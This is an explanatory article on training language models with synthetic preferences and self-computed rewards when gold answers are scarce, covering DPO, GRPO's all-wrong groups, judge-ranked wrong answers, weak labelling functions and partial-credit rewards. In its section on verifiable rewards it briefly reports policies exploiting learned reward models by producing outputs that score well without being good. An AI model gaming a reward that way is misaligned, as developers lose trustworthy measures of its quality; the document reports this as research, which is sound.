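# Training language models with synthetic preferences when correct answers are scarce

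## Why hard tasks run short of training signal

A synthetic preference is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better by a language model or a rule of thumb rather than by a person. Developers use these pairs, along with rewards that models compute for themselves, to train language models on tasks for which they have few or no correct answers. This training is part of post-training, which follows a model's long initial training on predicting text and turns it into a system that answers questions, writes programs or solves problems.

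Post-training needs some signal about which answers are good. For school arithmetic, this signal takes almost no effort to get, because a program can compare the model's final number with an answer key. A gold label is a trusted answer or judgement, whether it comes from an expert, an answer key or a reliable checker. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards. A verifier is a program, proof checker or language model that marks a single answer right or wrong. A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers.

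### Three shortages

Some tasks have no reference answer, such as open research questions, where nobody knows the answer. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives theorem proving and reasoning in low-resource languages as tasks where correct answers are unavailable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect the problem to grow as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields.

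More often, the answer can be found, but someone would have to pay for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, puts the cost of properly collecting human judgements at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. It describes a six-week contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. These prices are for comparing answers, and worked solutions to the same questions would presumably cost more per item.

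A reference answer in the dataset can also fail to help because the policy almost never produces an answer that matches it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy solved only about 35% of a difficult set of reasoning problems within sixteen attempts each. Reference solutions were available throughout, so more expert work on the answer key would not have helped.

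Difficulty alone does not leave a task without a reward. A hard theorem can be stated in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks proofs. The checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, and nobody needs to have a proof beforehand. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cautions that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the problem its author had in mind. So theorem proving, one of the examples from Yao and colleagues, lacks a reward only when the proofs are written in ordinary prose. If the theorem is beyond the policy, however, the checker correctly rejects every attempt, and the policy still has nothing to learn from.

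### From imitation to verifiable rewards

How much each shortage matters depends on the training method. The oldest and simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers more likely. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. By Lambert's count, the open recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) uses about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT needs a good answer for every prompt, so missing or expensive reference answers limit it directly. It may also limit how good the model can become. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that a model that copies human reasoning cannot surpass the human examples.

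Reward models ask people for less. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, which yields a preference pair with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. A second network then learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the difference in scores predicts the annotator's choice. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

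where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from, since the reward model has seen only answers like that model's and its scores mean less elsewhere.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the second network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective just described, reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the policy as it stood after SFT). The best possible policy under that objective has a known form:

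$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Write $h(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives $r = \beta\,h(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains nothing except probabilities from the two models:

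$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big).$$

Here $h$ uses the policy in training, so each log-ratio measures how far that policy has moved towards or away from an answer since training began. At the start both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the chosen answer's log-ratio rises to 2 and the rejected one's falls to −1, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap of 3 is scaled to 0.3 and the loss drops to about 0.55. The training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger effect for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, not on whether the chosen answer is correct.

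Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check for correctness. A verifier marks each sampled answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Tulu 3* introduced the name. According to Lambert, who worked on it, its developers first considered calling the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But the method doesn't require a known answer, since unit tests can check a new program without a reference solution.

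DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without SFT. It sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded correct final results and use of a prescribed format. The model's average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs by finding outputs that scored well without being good. It still used reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer.

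### What happens when every attempt fails

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, an idea of how well the policy usually does on a prompt, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. The standard method before GRPO trained another network, often as large as the policy, to estimate it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward. The advantage of answer $i$, the number that decides how hard training pushes for or against it, is

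$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $m$ the mean reward of the group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive value makes the tokens more likely, a negative value less.

Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8$, or about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training therefore makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. With only one success in eight, the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38, so training reinforces a rare correct answer even more strongly.

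If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is zero and so is the mean, which makes the numerator zero for each answer. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a general version of this in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the update on a prompt equals the contrast between the average correct and the average wrong answer, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. That factor is largest when half the answers are correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a wrong approach shared by the whole group goes unpenalised, so the policy does not learn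 to drop it.

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its samples are independent, all $G$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, the formula that *I-SDPO* (2026) uses. The table shows the probability of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^G$. A group size of 8 is common, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 16 and DeepSeekMath used 64.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
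|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight give the policy no training signal. Larger groups help but require more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem the policy solves half the time needs 11 samples to provide 95% of the signal from an unlimited group, while one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, a figure that includes problems that are too easy as well as those that are too hard.

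*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked for the effect in real training runs and found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) across checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence of harm than the size of the correlation suggests, because a worse model fails more problems almost by definition. The correlation would probably appear even if all-wrong groups did nothing worse than waste computation.

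Most of the usual remedies avoid the hard prompts. Lambert notes that many developers first test the starting model on each problem and keep those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects unanimous groups during training and samples replacements. Both methods make training more efficient, but the model doesn't learn from the hard problems they set aside.

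Another fix is to train on the all-wrong groups too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, without comparing it to the rest of its group, so an all-wrong group pushes the policy away from the answers it sampled. On average, this raises the chance that a future group contains a success. But the average update is proportional to the gradient of the success rate $p$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. For a policy that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, nearly all of the update is noise. *Max Out GRPO Signal* notes that when the success rate is exactly zero, no amount of sampling produces a signal.

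That paper's remedy is to give the policy the opening of a solution to complete, with the length of the opening set so that the policy succeeds about half the time. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* adds help from a stronger teacher model to the prompt. These methods can provide training signal on problems the policy can't solve alone, but they need either a worked solution or a stronger model.

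Another option is to change the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, recommends either an algorithm that discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward or a reward that can take a range of values. GRPO originally used a reward of the second kind. In *DeepSeekMath*, a learned model scored the answers, so eight wrong answers with eight different scores would have produced eight different advantages. All-wrong groups stopped providing a training signal when a right-or-wrong verifier replaced the learned model. Getting a signal from them again requires a way to judge which wrong answers are better.

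### Why a comparison asks less of the supervisor

Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data, and Rafailov and colleagues explain its spread similarly, noting that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a model has to find the shortest route through a network, and the correct length is 5. One attempt has length 8 and another has length 11. Both are wrong, but the first is less wrong. If both routes exist in the network, a supervisor can see this by adding up the segments, without finding the route of length 5.

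The chosen answer in a preference pair only has to be better than the rejected one, so both can be wrong. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, one half, however hard the prompt. Eight different wrong answers to one question provide no training signal for GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, but they form 28 pairs, and DPO updates the policy on each pair whose order is marked.

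Comparisons determine how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good. In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same constant to the rewards of both answers leaves the predicted preference unchanged. A policy could therefore improve many times and still end up with a wrong answer. The preference labels also have to be right more often than chance, or training pushes the policy in no useful direction. Comparing answers can be hard, too. To tell which of two failed proofs is closer to working, a supervisor may need to understand the theorem nearly as well as someone who could prove it.

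### Where a substitute signal can come from

The most direct substitute is a ranking by a judge. Yao and colleagues had language models compare wrong answers in pairs, or grade each from 0 to 5 and prefer the higher grade. AI feedback is also common outside hard problems and has replaced much of the work of human annotators. To train the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, the company's earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and only pairs with a clear average difference were kept in the final set of 66,000. A judge can assess prose that a string-matching program cannot, but the quality of its verdicts is limited by how well it understands the task.

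Sometimes the way a pair of answers was made determines which one is preferred, so nobody has to evaluate them. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the condition and once without, and pairs both poems with the full request. The poem requested with the condition becomes the chosen answer. This works as long as the procedure that should give the better answer usually does.

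A policy's own samples can also supply a signal. The policy answers a question many times, and training rewards the most common answer as though it were correct. This majority-vote reward needs no second model or reference answer, but it assumes that the most common answer tends to be right. A program must also be able to tell when two answers match, so the method suits a final number better than an essay. He et al. class it as an intrinsic reward, along with rewards for the model's confidence in its own output. They distinguish these from external rewards, which draw on something other than the model's state, such as unlabelled text or a task whose results are easier to check than to produce.

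When the quality of an answer depends on several things, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. A medical answer might earn points for naming the likely diagnosis and for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction. Partial credit spreads out the scores within a group of answers, so GRPO can favor the better ones even when none is fully correct. Writing the criteria takes expert effort, and any mistake in them carries over into the reward.

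Finally, the signal can come from a weak supervisor, a person or model less capable at the task than the policy it supervises. People will be weak supervisors on any task where models overtake them, and experiments today can use small models in their place. A weak supervisor cannot write the answers the policy should learn to give, but it may be able to tell which of two attempts is better, at least sometimes.

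## Ranking answers when none is known to be correct

Yao and colleagues call a preference pair wrong-over-wrong if both answers are wrong but the chosen one is less wrong. They tried several rules for choosing between the answers. Some use only the model's own samples, while others require a judge.

### Rules for ordering two answers

The cheapest rule counts repetitions. The model answers the question $m$ times, and each answer's score is its share of the samples:

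$$s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a].$$

If four of ten attempts at a shortest-path problem give a length of 8 and one gives 11, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, and 8 becomes the chosen answer. Like the majority-vote reward, this rule assumes that more common answers are better and that different samples can give the same answer, so it does not work for biographies, which rarely match. It also cannot rank two answers that each appear once.

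Token likelihood works for any text. A language model gives each token a probability $p_t$ as it writes, and the answer with the higher total log-probability wins:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log p_t.$$

Ranking answers by the total probability the model assigns them favors short answers, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token answer has a probability of 12% and a 40-token answer 1.5%. The ranking also fails whenever the model is confidently wrong.

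A judge can compare the two answers directly. Let $c(a_1,a_2)$ be 1 if the judge prefers the answer listed first, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 for a tie. Judges often favor a position regardless of content, so Yao and colleagues asked twice, with the order swapped:

$$f(a_1,a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(a_1,a_2) - c(a_2,a_1)\big].$$

A judge that picks $a_1$ in both orders gives $f = 1$, while one that picks whichever answer comes first gives $f = 0$, and the pair is discarded. GPT-4o gave the same verdict after the swap for 59.8% of pairs, Llama3-8B for 28.6% and GPT-3.5 for 12.8%. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with itself half the time, so the lower rates for Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5 suggest that position influenced their verdicts more than content did.

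Finally, the judge can grade each answer from 0 to 5, and the answer with the higher grade ranks higher. Yao and colleagues kept a pair only if its grades differed by more than a minimum margin, set to keep the top 50% or the top 10% of differences. Ten wrong answers to one question make 45 pairs, so the stricter margin leaves four or five per question on average. They showed the judge five answers at a time, which was slightly more accurate than grading them one at a time (72.3% against 71.0% on two of the tasks, with the stricter margin).

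The margin filter uses the size of a gap to decide whether a pair stays, and then ignores it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, keep more of this information when training a reward model. They start from signals of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly an annotator decided. These signals are hard to compare across people, because some annotators are quick about everything. So they rank comparisons from strongest to weakest only within a group of similar ones, for example those by one annotator, and train the reward model to reproduce the ranking. If $s_j$ is the predicted reward gap in comparison $j$, the probability that $j$ is the strongest of those not yet ranked is

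$$P(j) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

An artificial comparison with a gap of zero goes at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes the real gaps above zero. A group with one real comparison, whose gap is $s$, then gives $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. A judge's grades might serve as the strength signal, with comparisons grouped by question because a two-point gap may not mean the same thing on every question. This would extend the method, which Kaufmann and colleagues tested with response times, annotator agreement and simulated returns in control tasks.

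### Combining several weak heuristics

Before paying for a judge, a developer might try simple rules such as "prefer the longer answer". A labelling function is a small program that applies such a rule to two answers and either picks one or abstains. Its coverage is the share of pairs on which it picks an answer, and its accuracy is how often those picks are right. A label model combines the votes of several labelling functions into a single probability that one answer is better than the other.

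Suppose three functions vote on the same pair. The first is right 70% of the time and the other two 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The label model weights each vote by the log-odds that it is right, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for accuracy $q$, which gives 0.85 for the first function and 0.41 for each of the others. If all three pick answer A, the weights add up to 1.66, which the logistic function turns into an 84% probability that A is better. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, the combined weight for B is 0.81, slightly less than the 0.85 for A, so the probability that A is better is 51%.

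The weighted vote in this example always follows the best function, so its overall accuracy is the same, 70%. A plain majority vote would be slightly worse, at 69.6%. Combining the functions is useful because it shows which labels to trust. All three agree on 30% of pairs, and on those the label is right 84% of the time.

The label model also has to work out how accurate each function is. With gold labels it could simply count. Without them, it can use how often the functions agree. Write $c_i = 2q_i - 1$, so that a function at chance has $c_i = 0$, and let $g_{ij}$ be the share of pairs on which functions $i$ and $j$ agree. If their mistakes are independent, then $2g_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$, and three functions give enough equations to solve for each accuracy:

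$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}.$$

In the example, the first function agrees with each of the others on 54% of pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.08 / 0.04} = 0.4$, which is an accuracy of 70%. This estimate requires no gold labels, but it relies on the independence assumption. If two functions both indirectly reward length, they will agree often, which inflates the estimated accuracy of both.

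Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, tried the approach on four preference datasets. Their functions used an answer's length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, count of numbers, emotional tone and telltale phrases. They chose the rules by studying labeled pairs, so the method made gold labels go further but still needed them.

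On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices from the AI company Anthropic, none of the heuristics helped much. Length was right 52.4% of the time. The most accurate heuristic, a list of offensive words, reached 60% but applied to only 1.3% of pairs. The heuristics did better on MT-Bench, a much smaller set labelled mostly by graduate students, and on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Length alone was right 70.0% of the time on MT-Bench and 67.4% on one version of UltraFeedback, though it abstained on about 5% of pairs, which may slightly inflate its accuracy. The label model, which combined six heuristics, did no better than length, reaching 67.8% and 66.0% on the same sets. The heuristics probably overlap, since longer answers tend to contain more numbers and repeat more words.

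Filtering by confidence worked better, as in the example with three functions. A reward model trained on 2,863 gold pairs from that version of UltraFeedback had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 69.0%. Adding the 323 weakly labelled pairs with the highest confidence raised it to 71.0%. Larger additions could lower the score, as on another version of the dataset, where adding 21,242 weak pairs reduced it from 61.3% to 59.3%. With 14,472 gold pairs from HH-RLHF, weak labels did not help.

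The largest gain came on MT-Bench, where Hauptvogel and colleagues generated new answers with two 7-billion-parameter models and labelled them with the heuristics. Adding 16,522 of these pairs to 989 gold pairs raised F1 from 71.2% to 78.2%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the test set had only 386 pairs and this was the best result from the many training-set sizes they scored on it.

None of these rules checks whether an answer is true. When two models were asked to find the year Nebraska joined the union, one answered "1867" and the other "What year?", and the label model ranked the second answer higher. Surface heuristics are therefore a poor fit for tasks where the difficulty is getting the answer right. When Yao and colleagues ranked wrong answers by length, the ranking was right 47.4% of the time on the pairs with the largest length differences, slightly worse than chance.

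### How well judges rank wrong answers

Yao and colleagues needed tasks where they could measure how wrong an answer was, so that they could check the rankings. They chose four:

- Knowledge Crosswords has multiple-choice questions with three blanks to fill, and the measure is the share of blanks filled correctly.
- In the shortest-path task, the measure is how far the length of the proposed path is from the optimum, relative to the longest possible path.
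- For biographies of named people, a program called FActScore calculates the share of facts that passages from Wikipedia support.
- COM², a set of multiple-choice questions on common sense, relies on another model's rating of how plausible each option is.

These measures are proxies, and the last one is itself a model's opinion.

Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered every question ten times. The researchers removed the correct answers and paired up the rest, and the same three models judged the pairs. Averaged over all methods, the rankings agreed with the proxy 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4o's grades agreed most often, at 70.9% for the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps in grade and 64.1% for the top half. Its direct comparisons reached 56.2%, or 62.4% after the order swap was used to remove inconsistent ones.

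With no margin, GPT-4o's grades were right on only 39.3% of pairs. This figure counts ties as mistakes, and GPT-4o often gave two wrong answers the same grade, so it doesn't mean the grades were worse than guessing. A margin therefore helps partly by removing ties.

Judges were also worse at ranking their own answers. On Knowledge Crosswords, with the strict margin, GPT-4o was right on 79.3% of pairs from Llama3-8B, 83.5% from GPT-3.5 and 40.0% from itself. Llama3-8B, a much weaker judge, averaged 64.9% on GPT-4o's answers, against about 52% for GPT-4o, so shared misconceptions seem a better explanation than the difficulty of the questions GPT-4o gets wrong. Whatever led the model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right when the model grades it. For training, this suggests using a judge other than the model that wrote the answers.

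Accuracy fell as the comparisons got harder. On Knowledge Crosswords, judges were right 63.6% of the time when the answers differed by two blanks and 51.8% when they differed by one. Grading with the strict margin did better than direct comparison on the main tasks, but on a further test with chess puzzles and a wider range of graph problems it averaged 55.0%, against 58.5% for direct comparison. Models that solved a task more often also ranked its wrong answers more accurately, so judges are least reliable on the tasks where gold labels are hardest to get.

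### What a model learns from wrong answers

Yao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with DPO on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs per run. GPT-4o supplied the preferences, except in a control run, which used the proxy itself. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points, though the training pairs contained no correct answers. The answers that were still wrong were also closer to the correct answer than before.

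On shortest-path problems, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 29.2% with the best labels, and to 30.3% when the wrong answers came from all three models. Multiple-choice accuracy improved less, at best from 55.5% to 62.7% on Knowledge Crosswords and from 66.9% to 69.8% on COM². Yao and colleagues suggest that a fixed list of options leaves less room for improvement.

Training on right-over-wrong pairs, which match a correct answer with a wrong one, raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points over three tasks, excluding biographies. The best wrong-only setups gained about 7 points on the same tasks. But most of the advantage came from Knowledge Crosswords, where right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy to about 80%. On shortest-path problems, they reached only 15.3% with Llama3-8B's own answers and 26.8% with the mixed ones, less than the best wrong-only runs. A likely reason is that Llama3-8B solved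 few of these problems, so most of its correct answers came from problems it could already do, while wrong answers are available for every problem.

The method did not help on every task. On MedMCQA (medical questions) and SciBench (university science problems), which have no measure of partial wrongness, training left accuracy about the same or lowered it. In the worst run, accuracy on SciBench fell from 10.5% to 6.8%. On two tasks related to the training tasks but absent from the training data, answers became less wrong, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average. DPO was the only training method that worked without further tuning. On the shortest-path task, SimPO collapsed in all six setups and IPO in four, while ORPO and SPPO left the model worse than before.

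The researchers used gold labels to remove correct answers and to tune the learning rate, number of epochs and other settings on validation questions. Neither step is possible on a task without gold labels. Leaving the correct answers in might even help, since some pairs would then contain one and a decent judge would usually prefer it. The lack of tuning is more worrying, because the other training methods collapsed so easily.

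### Why better labels did not make a better model

Surprisingly, Yao and colleagues found no significant correlation between the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the resulting model. The table lists label accuracy alongside the accuracy of Llama3-8B after training on its own wrong answers.

| Labels from | Shortest path: labels right | Shortest path: accuracy after | Crosswords: labels right | Crosswords: accuracy after | Biographies: labels right | Biographies: accuracy after |
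|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 14.2% | – | 55.5% | – | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o, order swapped | 60.2% | 17.9% | 69.1% | 62.7% | 68.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o grades, top 50% | 60.5% | 20.3% | 73.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o grades, top 10% | 65.2% | 29.2% | 79.3% | 58.4% | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| The proxy itself | 100% | 18.2% | 100% | 57.6% | 100% | 10.8% |

More accurate labels produced a better model in every case on biographies, but a worse one in every case on Knowledge Crosswords. On shortest-path problems, training on labels that were right 65% of the time gave a model that scored 11 points higher than training on perfect labels.

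Chance could account for some of these differences. The test sets held a tenth of the questions, about 38 for shortest paths and 62 for Knowledge Crosswords. With ten answers per question, the standard error of a 20% score on 38 questions is between 2 and 6.5 points, depending on how similar answers to the same question are. Chance could produce the whole 5-point spread on Knowledge Crosswords, but it is less likely to explain the 11-point gap on shortest paths.

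The way DPO updates the model also gives a reason to expect only a weak relationship between label accuracy and performance. DPO initially weights all pairs equally, so a wrong label reverses a pair's update. If a fraction $q$ of the labels are right and the mistakes fall at random, the average update points in the same direction as with perfect labels but is $2q-1$ times as large. Labels that are 70.9% accurate thus give an average update about 42% as large. A higher learning rate or more epochs can partly make up for this, and Yao and colleagues searched over both. Random mistakes can explain why accurate labels helped so little, but not why perfect ones did worse.

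The size of the gap between paired answers may matter. The proxy run used any pair in which one path was closer to the optimum, however slightly, while the strict margin kept only pairs that GPT-4o rated far apart. Label accuracy counts both kinds equally. The delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model learns from the quality gap between the two answers, would predict an advantage for wider gaps. Some of GPT-4o's "mistakes" may also have been better labels than the proxy's. GPT-4o could see the reasoning when it graded, while the shortest-path proxy scores only the final path and can rank an answer with sound reasoning and one addition error below a lucky guess.

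The results for biographies fit this explanation. The program that ordered the biography pairs in the control run also determined which answers counted as correct in the test, so perfect agreement with the proxy was bound to help. The experiment gives little reason to disregard label quality, but it shows that a single accuracy figure leaves out much of what makes a label useful. Separating the explanations would require a study that varies label noise and gap size independently.

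### Getting a signal from all-wrong groups

GRPO needs a way to rank wrong answers even when gold labels exist, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *What Broke & Why* reports a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model. Less extreme cases are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 attempts per problem. Nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% were at the end.

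Attempts that receive the same reward can differ greatly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight failed attempts at a task in which the model could run code. Four used up their length budget without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. The other three ran code until they hit the limit on turns, then settled on an algorithm with a specific error. The method uses these failures to inform a teacher model. Other researchers have looked for ways to make the reward reflect such differences.

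#### Penalizing confidence

Feng and colleagues use the policy's own probabilities. Their method, LENS, gives wrong answer $i$ in an all-wrong group of $G$ answers the reward

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{c_i}{2c_{\max} - c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean, so that length does not dominate) and $c_{\max}$ the highest such value in the group. With $G = 16$, the most confident wrong answer always gets −1/16, or −0.0625. If its average is 0.8 per token, an answer at 0.6 gets −0.0375. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, so the confident mistake becomes less likely and the hesitant one more likely. Feng and colleagues multiply the result by 0.25 because they consider it a weaker signal than a verified answer.

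LENS raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 54.1% with ordinary GRPO to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B. It also raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by about 2 to 3 points. These results are averages of two runs. LENS also changes the rewards in groups with some correct answers, but separate tests showed strong gains from the all-wrong groups alone.

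This is the reverse of the likelihood rule that Yao and colleagues tried, which prefers the more probable of two wrong answers. They had to guess which answer was closer to the truth, but LENS does not, because a verifier has already found every answer wrong. Its penalty moves the policy away from a mistake it keeps making and towards other attempts, which the verifier can reward if they are correct. Without a verifier, the same penalty would also push the policy away from correct answers it is confident in.

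#### Partial credit

A teacher grading an exam might give marks for the steps before the first mistake. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, do this with a judge that finds the first wrong step. If $v$ is the share of steps before it, a wrong answer earns

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(v-\gamma)}}.$$

With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for instance, an answer that goes wrong after two of five steps scores 0.27, and one that goes wrong after four scores 0.95. The second answer then gets a positive advantage in a group where every answer is wrong.

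In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only on groups without a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.5% on AMC 2023 and from 17.1% to 20.4% on AIME 2024, two sets of competition problems. It fell slightly on MATH500, from 83.6% to 83.0%. Training only on correct answers raised accuracy on the competition problems less, to 66.9% and 18.8%. These results, from a different task and a larger model, support Yao and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from wrong answers alone.

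The gains over GRPO in full reinforcement learning runs were modest. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on nine mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 64.9% to 66.2% with partial credit, depending on the judge. Four other models gained 0.7 to 1.0 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% on AIME 2025 before this training, and every trained version scored lower. Chen and colleagues report that the method helps least when answers go wrong early or are very noisy. They gave the judge a reference solution for each problem, so the method suits tasks with known answers that the policy rarely finds.

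Partial credit has a side effect that Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, consider a flaw. Suppose a judge scores four wrong answers −2, −2, −2 and −1, on a scale where anything below 0 is wrong. The mean is −1.75, so the last answer is 0.75 above it, and GRPO makes a wrong answer more likely because the others were worse. CoRPO prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below the threshold for a correct answer:

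$$b = \max(R_{\min}, \text{group mean}).$$

With $R_{\min} = 0$, the advantages are −2, −2, −2 and −1. All four answers become less likely, especially the three worst. Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to rate solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Models trained on code with CoRPO did better on mathematics than those trained on code with GRPO, and models trained on mathematics with CoRPO did better on code than their GRPO counterparts.

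The objection is reasonable for a model that is close to solving a problem, since reinforcing a near miss can entrench it. It is weaker for a model that is far from a solution, because lowering the probability of every sampled answer mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers. The threshold is also hard to set without gold labels, because someone must know what score a correct answer would get. The DPO results of Yao and colleagues do not resolve the question, because DPO only raises the likelihood of one answer relative to another, which can happen while both become less likely.

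#### When the policy never succeeds

Some reward schemes that appear to give partial credit still depend on the policy succeeding occasionally. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this with a simple puzzle. A graph has a central node with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and the model must give the path from the center to the end of a particular branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never gave the correct path.

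Ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods meant for sparse rewards all left the success rate at zero. Two of the methods score each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, which they estimate by finishing the solution many times from that point. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero before and after every step, so every step scores zero. Using a stronger model to finish the solutions gave non-zero scores for at least half of the steps, but the policy then degenerated into repeating characters or words. The third method rewards the model when at least one of several attempts succeeds. It produced very large negative updates, and this policy also began to repeat itself.

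The same model learned the large puzzle when its training data included an equal share of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. A version trained this way solved about 85% of the large puzzles. The choice of easier puzzle mattered a lot. When the easier graphs had two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When the branches had two nodes, the model could solve the easier graphs by looking up one entry in a list, and it never learned to search.

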